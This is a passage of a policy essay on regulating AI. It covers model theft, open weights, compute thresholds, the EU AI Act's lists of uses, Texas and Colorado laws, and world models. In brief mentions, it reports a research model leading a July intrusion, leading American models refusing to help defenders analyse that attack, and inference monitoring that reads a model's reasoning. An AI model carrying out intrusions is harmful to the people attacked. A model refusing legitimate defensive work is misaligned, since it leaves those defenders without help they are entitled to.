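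Theft is the clearest case for regulating development. Rules that applied only after release would leave a model's weights unprotected during the period when only the developer should have them, and rules on use won't stop a thief who ignores the law. Methods are harder to protect than weights because an engineer who leaves the company can remember some of them.

### Published weights

Stealing a model has roughly the same effect as releasing it openly, except that the theft is secret and gives the model to one recipient. After a research model led the July intrusion, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access. Meta could not do the same to an open model with copies on thousands of private computers.

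Release is therefore the decisive moment for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. Someone who stole the model a week before publication would gain only a week's head start, while a fault that testers miss will stay in every copy. If users found that a hosted Alder could help make a nerve agent, the developer could add a filter for everyone that afternoon. If the weights had been published, the same discovery would alert everyone with a copy to the ability. The developer could issue a safer version, but criminals would have no reason to install it.

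Irreversible release also has advantages for defenders, partly because nobody can withdraw a published model from them in an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, leading American models refused to process the data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and ran it on its own computers so that the stolen credentials stayed in-house. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said that defenders need powerful tools within hours or minutes.

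OpenAI argues that rules for frontier models should not become rules against open weights, because most open models compete on cost and control and are behind the frontier. OpenAI makes most of its money from hosted models but publicly supports open ones, so its position is hard to explain by self-interest alone. The argument is sound for weak models, which are much less dangerous to publish, though publishing them is just as permanent. It will weaken as open models improve, and OpenAI expects them to soon match the abilities used in the July intrusion. An American rule on releasing weights would then apply to Meta, but it would not stop an attacker abroad from downloading the next model that Zhipu AI publishes.

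## How compute thresholds and lists of uses have aged

A rule that is strict about powerful open models and lenient about weak ones has to distinguish between them. Lawmakers have mostly done this with a compute threshold, which classifies models by how much computation went into training them. Rules on use rely on a list of activities, such as hiring, lending and medical care. Both kinds of rule depended on predictions about the technology. The oldest examples date from 2021 and 2023, so there is now some evidence of how accurate those predictions were.

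### Why lawmakers chose training compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023, requiring companies to report to the government on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU's AI Act set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ and presumes that general-purpose models above it pose a "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties. California's legislators used 10²⁶ in SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill's supporters wanted it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

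*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives several reasons to base rules on training compute. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and nobody can train a leading model without a great deal of it. Compute is a number, so it leaves less room for argument than a word like "dangerous", and an official can verify it afterwards. Reaching the threshold costs millions of dollars, so universities and small firms stay below it. Most importantly for a development rule, a company can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

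The estimate is simple. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the computation for pretraining as roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Suppose a company plans to train a model called Cedar, with one trillion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Leading models seemed to use about that many tokens in early 2025, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025). Training Cedar would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵, operations. The company therefore knows in advance that Cedar will be well above the EU's threshold and just below California's.

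Nobody had found that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. Pistillo and colleagues accept that computation is an imprecise guide to risk. They want officials to use the threshold only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and they want a way to update it.

### More ability from longer thinking

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The following month, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1 did much better than any other frontier model at mathematics and coding. They think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a far smaller version that also beat many frontier models at both. A few months later, the similarly small o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding. Google, DeepSeek and most other leading developers soon built reasoning models of their own.

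A model can use extra inference compute to reason for longer, or to make many attempts and choose the best. Suppose Cedar solves a hard programming problem in 10% of its attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The company got from 10% to 88% without extra training. The method works only if somebody can recognise the right answer, for example by running the program.

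The idea predates 2024. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program DeepMind built in 2017, played far better when it could search ahead than when it relied on its trained network alone. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain why language-model developers were slower to use this approach. Early models wrote so poorly that extra attempts helped little, and users wanted instant replies. A developer also pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. The drafters of the thresholds were relying on a pattern that held for language models at the time.

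Extra computation at inference may replace some training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) discusses a hypothesis that the two trade off evenly, so that a model with half the training and twice the inference performs equally well. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer.

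If the trade-off is even, the smaller model would need about 100 times as much computation for each answer. That would be ruinously expensive for a company with millions of customers, so such a company has good reason to keep paying for large training runs. But someone who wanted a single working cyberattack could afford it. The loophole is therefore easiest to exploit for rare, valuable misuse, which is what the thresholds were meant to guard against.

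Ansari compared the EU's threshold, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary frontier code and found that none attached any duty to inference. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a new evaluation when a model gains a lot of inference compute, but only if the model is already in the high-risk group. A small model that becomes dangerous because users run it for longer on each problem would never enter that group through the compute threshold.

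Training compute still matters, however. Google DeepMind attributed part of Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend gain to extra computation, although Caputo had described growing evidence in early 2025 that pretraining was reaching its limits, partly because the world might contain only about 300 trillion tokens of text. High training compute is still a good sign that a model is powerful, but low compute has become a much weaker sign that it isn't.

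### What counts as training

Deciding which computation to count is harder than it appears. When governments began to discuss thresholds, pretraining used about 99% of a model's training compute. By 2025, industry observers thought post-training used 10 to 20%, and many expected the share to rise.

If Cedar's post-training takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 9.5 × 10²⁵, still below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several further questions a legislature would have to answer, and the table applies three of them to Cedar. Each row counts only the item it describes.

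| Should the law count this? | What happened to Cedar | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that produced synthetic data | An older model of the same size wrote 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens | Rises to 1.05 × 10²⁶ |
| Work lost in a failed run | The company had to repeat a fifth of pretraining after a crash | Rises to 1.13 × 10²⁶ |
| Learning after release | Cedar keeps learning as it works, using 2 × 10²⁴ operations a month | Passes 10²⁶ in the third month |

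If the answer to any of these questions were yes, Cedar would be a regulated model. Counting the computation lost in the crash would be odd, because it added nothing to Cedar's ability. Counting continual learning would be even more awkward, because Cedar would cross the threshold after its release, too late for pre-release duties. If the law counted all the computation a model did while it was learning in deployment, most popular models would eventually cross the threshold, whatever they could do.

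Thresholds that count each model separately can also miss groups of small models. If the company divided a task among 50 specialised models, each trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, none would reach even the EU's threshold, although together they would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. But adding up the totals would also be misleading if the company ran 50 copies of one model, because it would have trained that model only once.

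If Alder, which is above the compute threshold, discovered a new design that let its developer train an equally strong successor with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, should the successor inherit Alder's legal status? Would the answer change if engineers had done half the design work?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that each of these questions has many reasonable answers, and that lawmakers would have to specify one precisely while the methods were still changing. Two states with the same compute threshold could treat Cedar differently. Companies would also have a reason to finish just below the threshold, and officials would have to audit training runs to catch them. Outsiders cannot check because developers rarely publish their figures. In 2025, the public still did not know whether o1 or o3 had passed 10²⁶.

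### A line that needs to move both ways

A threshold would age even if everyone agreed on how to count. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed for a given ability halves every 12 months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ after

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years

Recent estimates are mostly faster than that. Gundlach and colleagues use a figure of 2.8-fold a year, which halves the compute needed about every eight months and cuts it tenfold in 2.2 years. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a range from twofold to sixfold a year, so a tenfold cut would take between 1.3 and 3.3 years. Alder took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At 2.8-fold a year, a rival could match it with less than 10²⁶ after about 13 months and with less than 10²⁵ after 3.3 years. The 2.8-fold figure reflects progress in predicting text, so the compute needed for a particular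 skill, such as hacking, could fall faster or slower.

The compute used in the largest training runs is growing four to five times a year, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. At that rate, a company whose biggest model took 10²⁵ operations would pass 10²⁶ in 17 to 20 months, and one that started at 10²⁴ would pass it in about three years.

Whether a compute threshold has become too high or too low depends on its purpose. It has to fall every year to keep covering models with a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner make a nerve agent, but it has to rise to keep covering only the leading models. The table starts a threshold for each purpose at 10²⁶ and moves it at the estimated rate.

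| Years after the law passes | Line that follows a fixed ability | Line that follows the largest training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 to 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 to 12.5 × 10²⁷ |

After three years the two lines differ by a factor of at least 1,400. A fixed threshold at 10²⁶ lies between them, so it misses small models that have the original ability and covers models that are far behind the leaders. The EU's Act requires the European Commission to keep the Act's criteria in line with the technology, but it doesn't specify whether that means raising or lowering the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so its sponsors have in effect chosen to follow the leaders.

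Lowering a compute threshold to keep covering models of a fixed ability would soon become impractical. After six years the threshold would be about 2 × 10²³ operations, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Officials would then be supervising a very large number of small developers, many of them harmless.

California's legislators added a $100 million cost condition to SB 1047 as a partial fix, because critics had pointed out that falling prices would push ordinary models over the compute threshold. The bill also covered modified versions of covered models if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

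The cost condition protects small firms, but as computation gets cheaper, it could also let a company stay outside the law with a model far more capable than its drafters had in mind. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. If $100 million had paid for 10²⁶ operations when the bill passed, it would pay for 2.7 × 10²⁶ three years later. With three years of better methods as well, those operations would achieve what 6 × 10²⁷ could have achieved at the start.

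Gundlach and colleagues also argue that extra computation buys less and less. In the formula they use, a model's average error in predicting text is

1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the training compute. Going from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶ lowers the error only from 1.84 to 1.80. If abilities follow this error closely, either line now separates models that are nearly alike. But the authors are unsure whether their formula holds for models that learn from their own practice instead of from human writing, and that kind of training is how o1 and its successors improved.

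### The EU's list of uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few practices and put strict duties on a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Its rules depended on a system's intended purpose. This suited software that did one job, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made that gap urgent.

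Under the 2021 approach, Alder's developer could have stayed off the list by not advertising Alder for any listed use. The recruitment firm that built on Alder would then have been responsible for training it had never seen and couldn't change. Treating every general-purpose model as high-risk would have been too strict, because a model used mostly to draft emails would have had to meet standards meant for hospitals and courts. Legislators instead added a separate chapter with duties for developers of general-purpose models, and stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They used this compute threshold to address the problems with a list of uses, but the release of o1 exposed the weakness of compute thresholds within two months of the Act's entry into force.

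The EU AI Act's list of uses has aged fairly well. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current entries, which include recruitment, creditworthiness, education, biometrics, migration and the courts. An employer who sorts CVs with a 2026 model falls under the same entry as one who used much simpler software in 2021. The list has gaps, though. Apps that make fake nude images of real people became widespread after the Act passed, and legislators had to add the ban that took effect this December.

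The larger failure was administrative. The technical standards explaining how companies could comply with the high-risk rules were late, and so were the authorities that governments needed to set up to enforce them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives these delays as the reason for postponing the duties for listed uses to December 2027 and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028.

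The dates in the chapter on general-purpose models did not change. The duties in that chapter began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The EU has therefore regulated the least predictable technology first. The duties for familiar uses like credit scoring will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

Many systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even then. If the recruitment firm starts selling its CV sorter in November 2027, the rules won't apply unless the firm later changes the design significantly. Replacing Alder with a much more capable successor might count as a significant change, but the firm and the regulator could easily disagree. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

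Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the law's changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels only gave itself more time. The text mostly supports this, since it leaves the list of stand-alone high-risk uses unchanged. But it does make some real cuts. For example, software inside a product no longer counts as a safety component if it only assists the user or improves performance. Legal 500 points out that legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying the rules to the publication of standards. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce the rules without them or postpone the rules again.

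### Texas and Colorado

American states also tried lists of uses. Texas's HB 1709 would have required impact assessments very widely, because it defined a "decision" to include small choices leading to a larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company could have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Legislators seriously considered the bill until mid-March 2025, and proposals with the same framework appeared in at least a dozen states. Texas then passed a narrower law, HB 149, which took effect in January 2026 and mainly prohibits certain intentional abuses.

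Colorado got further, and Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 but publicly asked legislators to revise it. The law would have required companies to guard against discrimination by "high-risk" systems, with a legal duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect.

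The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers seven areas, including employment, housing, insurance and health care. It drops the earlier law's duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). A company must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days. They can ask for a human review, which the company must provide if commercially reasonable.

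The new law accounts for general-purpose models by exempting chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for such decisions, provided that their terms of use forbid that use. If an employer in Denver pastes 40 CVs into a chatbot that runs on Alder and asks for the best five, it probably has to notify the applicants, because it intends to use the answer in hiring. But Alder's developer doesn't owe the employer any documentation, because it never offered the chatbot for that purpose. A rejected applicant would learn that the employer had used a chatbot, but very little about how it had ranked the CVs.

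The law's exclusion for tools that an individual uses only to summarise or organise information for a human to review may also age badly. It makes sense for a program that sorts files by date, but a language model's summary could omit an applicant's best qualification and so decide the outcome without producing a score. Lawyers will probably argue over whether the exclusion covers such a summary.

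HB 1709 and Colorado's first law ran into trouble mainly because they would have demanded so much of ordinary employers, not because a new kind of AI had made their lists obsolete. That is only weak evidence that lists last longer than thresholds, because no American or European regulator has yet enforced a broad list of high-risk uses against a modern general-purpose model.

### How quickly lawmakers can repair a rule

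| Repair | Example | Time needed | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation after a review | EU simplification law | Eight months from proposal to entry into force | One amendment in the Act's first two years |
| New legislation after a dispute | Colorado's replacement law | 13 days from introduction to signature, after two years of argument | Once |
| Delegated power | European Commission can change the compute line | Three to six months for objections, plus drafting | Line still 10²⁵ in September 2026 |
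| Capability trigger | Cyber benchmark in the US voluntary scheme | Depends on testing each model | President Trump ordered it in June 2026 |
| Rules on inference | Checks on cloud services that run models | Much of the technology already exists | No duty in the three schemes that Ansari compared |

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices regularly, and the simplification law cites that duty as background to the ban on fake nude images. But a review can only recommend changes, so Parliament and the Council still had to pass a law, and companies then had more than four months to comply. The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), started the process in November of that year, and the new ban began to apply just over a year later.

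In principle, delegated powers are faster. The Commission can change the compute threshold or the list of high-risk uses by itself, and the change stands unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six. The powers last for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless one of the two institutions opposes it. Yet Ansari still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ operations in September 2026. By the 2.8-fold estimate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations when the Act entered into force took only about a ninth as many by that September.

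The delay may be sensible, because the Commission would have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, and each change would upset companies that had planned around the old number. But the threshold's supporters defended it on the understanding that officials would update it, and if they don't, it gives no more protection than a fixed number. Updating also failed under Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to replace its 10²⁶ threshold with better definitions. The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order four months later.

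With a capability trigger, regulators don't have to guess where a model's abilities come from. The EU's AI Act has one alongside its compute threshold, which lets the Commission decide that a model below 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Caputo doubts that this will do much, because the Commission has limited staff and must first choose which models to examine. It will look at a few well-known companies and rely on the compute figure for the rest. That would miss a small firm like Birch, whose virology model becomes dangerous through further training on somebody else's work.

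A capability trigger also takes effect late, because nobody can test Cedar's abilities until the company has at least partly trained it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that abilities are hardest to measure during training. A legislature that wants duties to begin earlier has to use a rougher measure, such as the company's spending or the model's computation, which the company can calculate before training starts. SB 53 combines computation with annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act adds AI spending. Under either, a developer that is large enough and has one model above 10²⁶ operations cannot escape most duties by splitting the rest of its work among small models.

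The newest proposal is to regulate inference directly. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run, such as identifying the customers of cloud services, checking that a provider is running the model it claims to, and reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Ansari judged that 15 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. A second person checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed with five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

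The ratings show only that the technology exists, not that it is reliable enough for a regulator. The methods work when the company running the model cooperates and its users are not especially skilled, but Ansari found none adequate against a government determined to evade them. The methods also raise a privacy problem that thresholds avoid, because officials have to learn something about people's questions to know how they use a model, but not to check a training run.

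Open models are the hardest case. If Birch publishes its virology model, someone can run it on their own computers, where no cloud provider can monitor it, and remove its safeguards with further training. They can also run it on a problem for as long as they can pay for the electricity. Controls on inference would therefore mostly miss a model that a threshold on training compute might already have missed before release.

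## World models as a test of both approaches

Lawmakers based their compute thresholds on experience with language models, and their lists of high-risk uses mostly cover decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. World models fit neither pattern well. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a world model as a system that builds a working representation of an environment and predicts how it changes in response to action. Companies want to use world models in cars, robots, factories and hospitals, where a wrong prediction could injure someone.

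### Two ways to predict what happens next

A language model predicts the next words in a text. If told that a car brakes hard on an icy road, it will probably write that the car skids, because people have often written about skidding on ice. A world model receives a view of the road and a braking command, and predicts where the car will be a moment later. It should also be able to predict what would have happened if the driver had steered around an obstacle instead, even if its training included no such manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning and consider it a key difference between world models and language models.

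Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system, makes its predictions as video frames. When a user turns left in a scene, the model generates the next frame as it would look after the turn, then uses that frame to generate the one after it. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), explains that engineers have to program gravity, collisions and lighting into a video game, whereas a generative world model learns them from its training videos. Genie 3 didn't need labels for the actions in its training videos, because it inferred the actions from the changes between frames.

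A world model's small mistakes can grow because each prediction becomes the input for the next. An error that grew by 1% at every step would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps. When Google DeepMind introduced Genie 3 in 2025, its scenes stayed coherent for only a few minutes before objects began to shift or vanish.

Researchers at Meta, including Yann LeCun, and at the Montreal institute Mila published V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. During training they hid parts of each video, and the system predicted a compact list of numbers describing what was happening in the hidden parts instead of generating pictures of them. It could ignore the colour of a falling ball and still learn that balls fall. Tran reports that in early comparisons, systems of this type performed about as well as generative ones with roughly 1.5 to 6 times less training data, though researchers don't yet know whether the advantage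 holds at a larger scale.

According to Chatellier (2026), in *Y a-t-il des humains dans les World Models*, an article from the innovation laboratory of France's data-protection authority, the world model V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then adapted it to a robot arm with only 62 hours of recorded robot actions. A robot with such a model can predict the results of several possible movements and choose the one that brings it closest to its goal. The arm could handle objects and settings that were not in its training.

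Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and a co-author of the brief, sorts world models by function. The table combines her categories with the brief's account of their progress and how to evaluate them.

| Category | What it produces | Example | Progress by July 2026 | What an evaluator should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Images or video of a scene | A view of a planned hospital wing | Companies already sell products | For concept art, whether the scene looks convincing |
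| Simulator | An environment that behaves consistently | A test of whether a bridge can bear a military convoy | Early, because physical data is scarce | Whether the geometry and physics are correct |
| Planner | Actions for a machine | Guidance for a robot in a damaged building | Least mature; some vehicles and robots work reliably in limited settings | Whether it works repeatedly in varied, real conditions |

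The categories overlap. Nvidia's Cosmos generates video, but Cosmos Policy, a version with further training, outputs commands for a robot's motors. Experts disagree about what counts as a world model. Chatellier excludes ordinary video generators such as OpenAI's Sora because users can't act inside the videos and see what changes. A law that applied to "world models" by name would first have to define the term, and a company could avoid the law by calling its product something else.

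### What a compute threshold would miss

Dogwood is a hypothetical world model that a carmaker trains to predict traffic. It has 10 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens of video and sensor readings. If the formula for pretraining a language model also holds roughly for Dogwood, its training takes

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ operations

The EU's threshold for the riskiest models is about 17 times this figure, and California's is about 167 times. If the carmaker used a design like V-JEPA 2's and needed only a sixth of the data, the figure would fall to 10²³. Either way, the carmaker could install Dogwood in 100,000 cars, and a regulator could not tell from either figure whether the cars would brake in time.

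Compute matters for world models too. Wayve, a self-driving technology company, found that its world model improved predictably with more data and compute, much as language models do. The largest world models may therefore eventually cross existing compute thresholds. But there is no reason to expect a driving model to become dangerous at the same amount of compute as a language model.

Under the EU's method, some of a simulator's computation could also count towards another model's total. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), developers must count the computation they use to generate synthetic training data, even data they later discard. If Alder's developer used Dogwood to generate practice scenes for Alder's successor, the computation used to generate those scenes would count towards the successor's total. The computation used to train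 Dogwood might not count, because developers can leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers.

### Whether the EU's definition covers a system without words

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, without mentioning text. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission thinks generating language gives a model a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output, because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason.

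A generator that builds an explorable scene from a written description, such as World Labs' Marble, could meet the output condition, though its developer might argue that a scene is not a video. Dogwood would not meet it because it turns steering commands into predicted traffic. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and specialises in weather or physical systems. If it can do only a narrow set of tasks, it isn't a general-purpose model. The same applies to a model that only plays chess or video games.

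The test allows exceptions in both directions. A model that fails it still counts as general-purpose if it displays significant generality. A successor to V-JEPA 2 that could run a kitchen, a warehouse and an operating theatre could well count, even if it generated no language. But its developer would have to judge how general it was, and could reasonably read the Commission's examples as a sign that the rules didn't apply. The guidelines are also not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

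A model's status may also depend on what someone connects to it. Tran reports that a V-JEPA system paired with a language model can answer questions about a video. The pair generates text, so it could pass the Commission's test, while the same V-JEPA system connected to a robot arm would fail. Similarly, the basic version of Cosmos might pass and Cosmos Policy might not. A version that describes the world is therefore more likely to qualify than one that moves things in it, although the second can do more direct physical harm.

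The European Commission has partly solved this problem by treating everything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model. If the basic version of Cosmos qualified, Nvidia couldn't avoid its duties by training a robot version. According to the Commission, a different company that adapted the model would take on a developer's duties only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute. Training on 62 hours of robot data would presumably use far less.

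A developer whose model falls outside the definition wouldn't owe robot makers any documents about the model's abilities and limits. The Commission also couldn't designate the model as a systemic risk, since that power applies only to general-purpose models. The criteria for designation would otherwise suit world models fairly well. Under *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act, the Commission must consider a model's types of input and output and the state of the art for each, so it could compare one world model with others instead of with chatbots.

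A developer could owe duties for a qualifying model even if it never sold the model. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product or service it provides to others. If Dogwood were general-purpose, the carmaker might therefore owe duties even if it used the model only to train the software in cars it sold in Europe. Alder's developer could face the same question about the code Alder writes for its products.

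The EU could fix the definition much faster than it fixed the original list of uses. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others warned in August 2021 that the draft had no answer to general-purpose models. The duties for those models began four years later. Guidelines need no vote in Parliament, and the Commission has said it will review them as the technology changes. It may later use benchmarks in the test, but it would first need one that measures generality in a system that can't answer questions.

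### Who holds the data

World models need records that link actions to their results, such as a robot's movements, a remote operator's commands or the logs of a fleet of vehicles. Developers can't scrape this data from the internet, so they have to operate machines to collect it. This favors companies that already have many machines in use. Tran makes the same point about jet engines and chemical plants, where extra computation can't replace readings from the equipment. Industrial firms may therefore lead in some kinds of AI without resembling the laboratories that current laws were written for.

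Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger would cover some world models because of how much their owners spend. A company like Google would have to report on anything it trained, including a successor to Genie 3 that fell far below any compute threshold. LeCun's AMI Labs would have to spend, in a single year, almost all the money it has raised to qualify.

A manufacturer that modelled its jet engines would not be covered, however much it spent, because its research would be too narrow. This is mostly sensible, since aviation authorities already supervise engines, and a law covering every company with a large industrial AI budget would apply to hundreds of harmless projects. The exemption is harder to defend when the risk is that someone steals the model. Tran argues that the difficult part of attacking an industrial control system is understanding the plant well enough to cause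 a particular kind of damage, and that a model trained on data from such plants could make this easier. A duty to protect the model from theft would have to depend on the type of data or the industry rather than on the company's AI budget.

V-JEPA 2 is some evidence that data may be less of a barrier than Zhang and colleagues fear. Its 62 hours of robot data amount to less than eight working days, so a small company that started with a published model could collect as much. But moving objects with a robot arm is much easier than driving through a city, and a short recording will miss rare events. If small amounts of data prove sufficient for harder tasks, both useful and dangerous abilities will spread to companies well below any spending threshold.

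The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the development of world models, whatever their design, and protects people whose personal data is used in training. Chatellier explains that developers should consider before training which personal data they need. Recordings from smart glasses or touch sensors may be especially sensitive, because they can reveal how a person lives and moves. Whether the GDPR applies depends on whose data a company uses, so the Commission doesn't need to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

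The GDPR is still difficult to apply here. Zhang and colleagues point out that engineers may not know which data a simulator needs until they have partly developed it. They suggest applying the limits in stages, so that a developer would validate a simulator and then delete the raw recordings that were no longer needed. Simulators could also reduce surveillance if carmakers did more of their testing in simulation and filmed fewer real streets.

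### Rules for cars, medical devices and machines

Product rules apply to a dangerous machine whether it runs on a language model, a world model or neither. In the EU, the AI Act's full high-risk rules will apply to medical devices. For motor vehicles, aircraft and trains, the Act relies mainly on each industry's existing laws to incorporate its requirements, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

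In July 2026 the EU moved machinery into the same group as vehicles. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply from 2 August 2028. A surgical robot and a warehouse robot could therefore contain the same world model but follow different rules. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements for medical devices if device law gives equal or better protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where.

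A part of a product counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure could endanger health and safety. Software that predicts whether a warehouse robot is about to hit someone would qualify. Software that only chooses the quickest route probably wouldn't, unless a mistake could send the robot into a person. The regulator doesn't have to know how either program works, and the same rule can apply when a better design replaces one of them.

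Rules for a robot are harder to apply to the simulator used to train it, because the simulator isn't part of the robot and may run entirely on another company's computers. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover the quality of training data, so the maker of a surgical robot would be responsible for the quality of any simulated operations it used for training. But the maker may have no way to inspect the simulator that produced them.

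American rules have a similar gap. Tran notes that separate agencies approve aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, and that each covers only some of the areas where world models may be used. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems requires evaluation under hostile conditions but doesn't address whether the simulated world a system was trained in was trustworthy.

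Product rules also offer little protection against deliberate misuse. A model that guides an aid convoy through a disaster zone could guide a weapon through the same streets. Tran expects drones with world models to depend less on satellite navigation, which armies in Ukraine routinely jam, and worries that good general simulators could help poorer states develop advanced weapons with fewer physical tests. None of these users would ask a product regulator for approval. Export controls on chips might slow them, but would not stop a state with good physical data and modest computers.

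### Safeguards that follow the use

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards should depend on where and how people use a system, and should become stricter as that use gets closer to safety-critical simulation or physical action. An architect's renderer would need little oversight, while a planner that controls a robot among hospital patients would need a great deal. They reject separate capability thresholds for renderers, simulators and planners, because the categories are merging and companies could easily game or outgrow the thresholds. They also think rigid rules would be premature.

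The authors disclose that HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, which both build world models. They also disclose that Li is chief executive and co-founder of World Labs, which sells Marble, and is on partial leave from Stanford. They say that they worked independently and that no outside organisation determines HAI's conclusions.

Their main recommendation would suit World Labs, because it puts much of the burden on whoever installs a model in a car or hospital. Other recommendations would suit it less, such as having independent evaluators choose the test conditions as well as run the tests, and giving public agencies access to vendors' simulators. Readers also don't have to trust the authors to accept the argument about merging categories, since Cosmos already generates video in one version and controls robots in another.

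Tran similarly thinks oversight may shift from tests before release towards monitoring, recalls and liability, because some world models are hard to test. Evaluators can read what a language model writes and watch the video that Genie 3 generates, but V-JEPA 2 produces lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person. Its training also encourages it to discard details it treats as irrelevant. If it discards something important, people may find out only when a robot does something wrong.

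These methods suit cars better than they suit open language models, because a carmaker can recall its vehicles or update their software. Vehicle accidents also leave evidence. To help investigators, Zhang and colleagues want physical systems to keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, inferred and did. In a system like V-JEPA 2, the inferred state would be another unreadable list of numbers, so the record might show that the robot turned left but not why.

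Recalls also come after the first accidents. Suppose a fault in 10,000 cars causes a crash whenever one brakes suddenly in the rain, and each car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to do so on a wet day. The manufacturer should expect ten crashes on the first wet day, before it has any reason to order a recall. Tran accepts that monitoring may need support from safeguards that don't rely on observing behaviour, such as limits built into a system's design or separate software that can stop it.

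### When the test contains the same mistake

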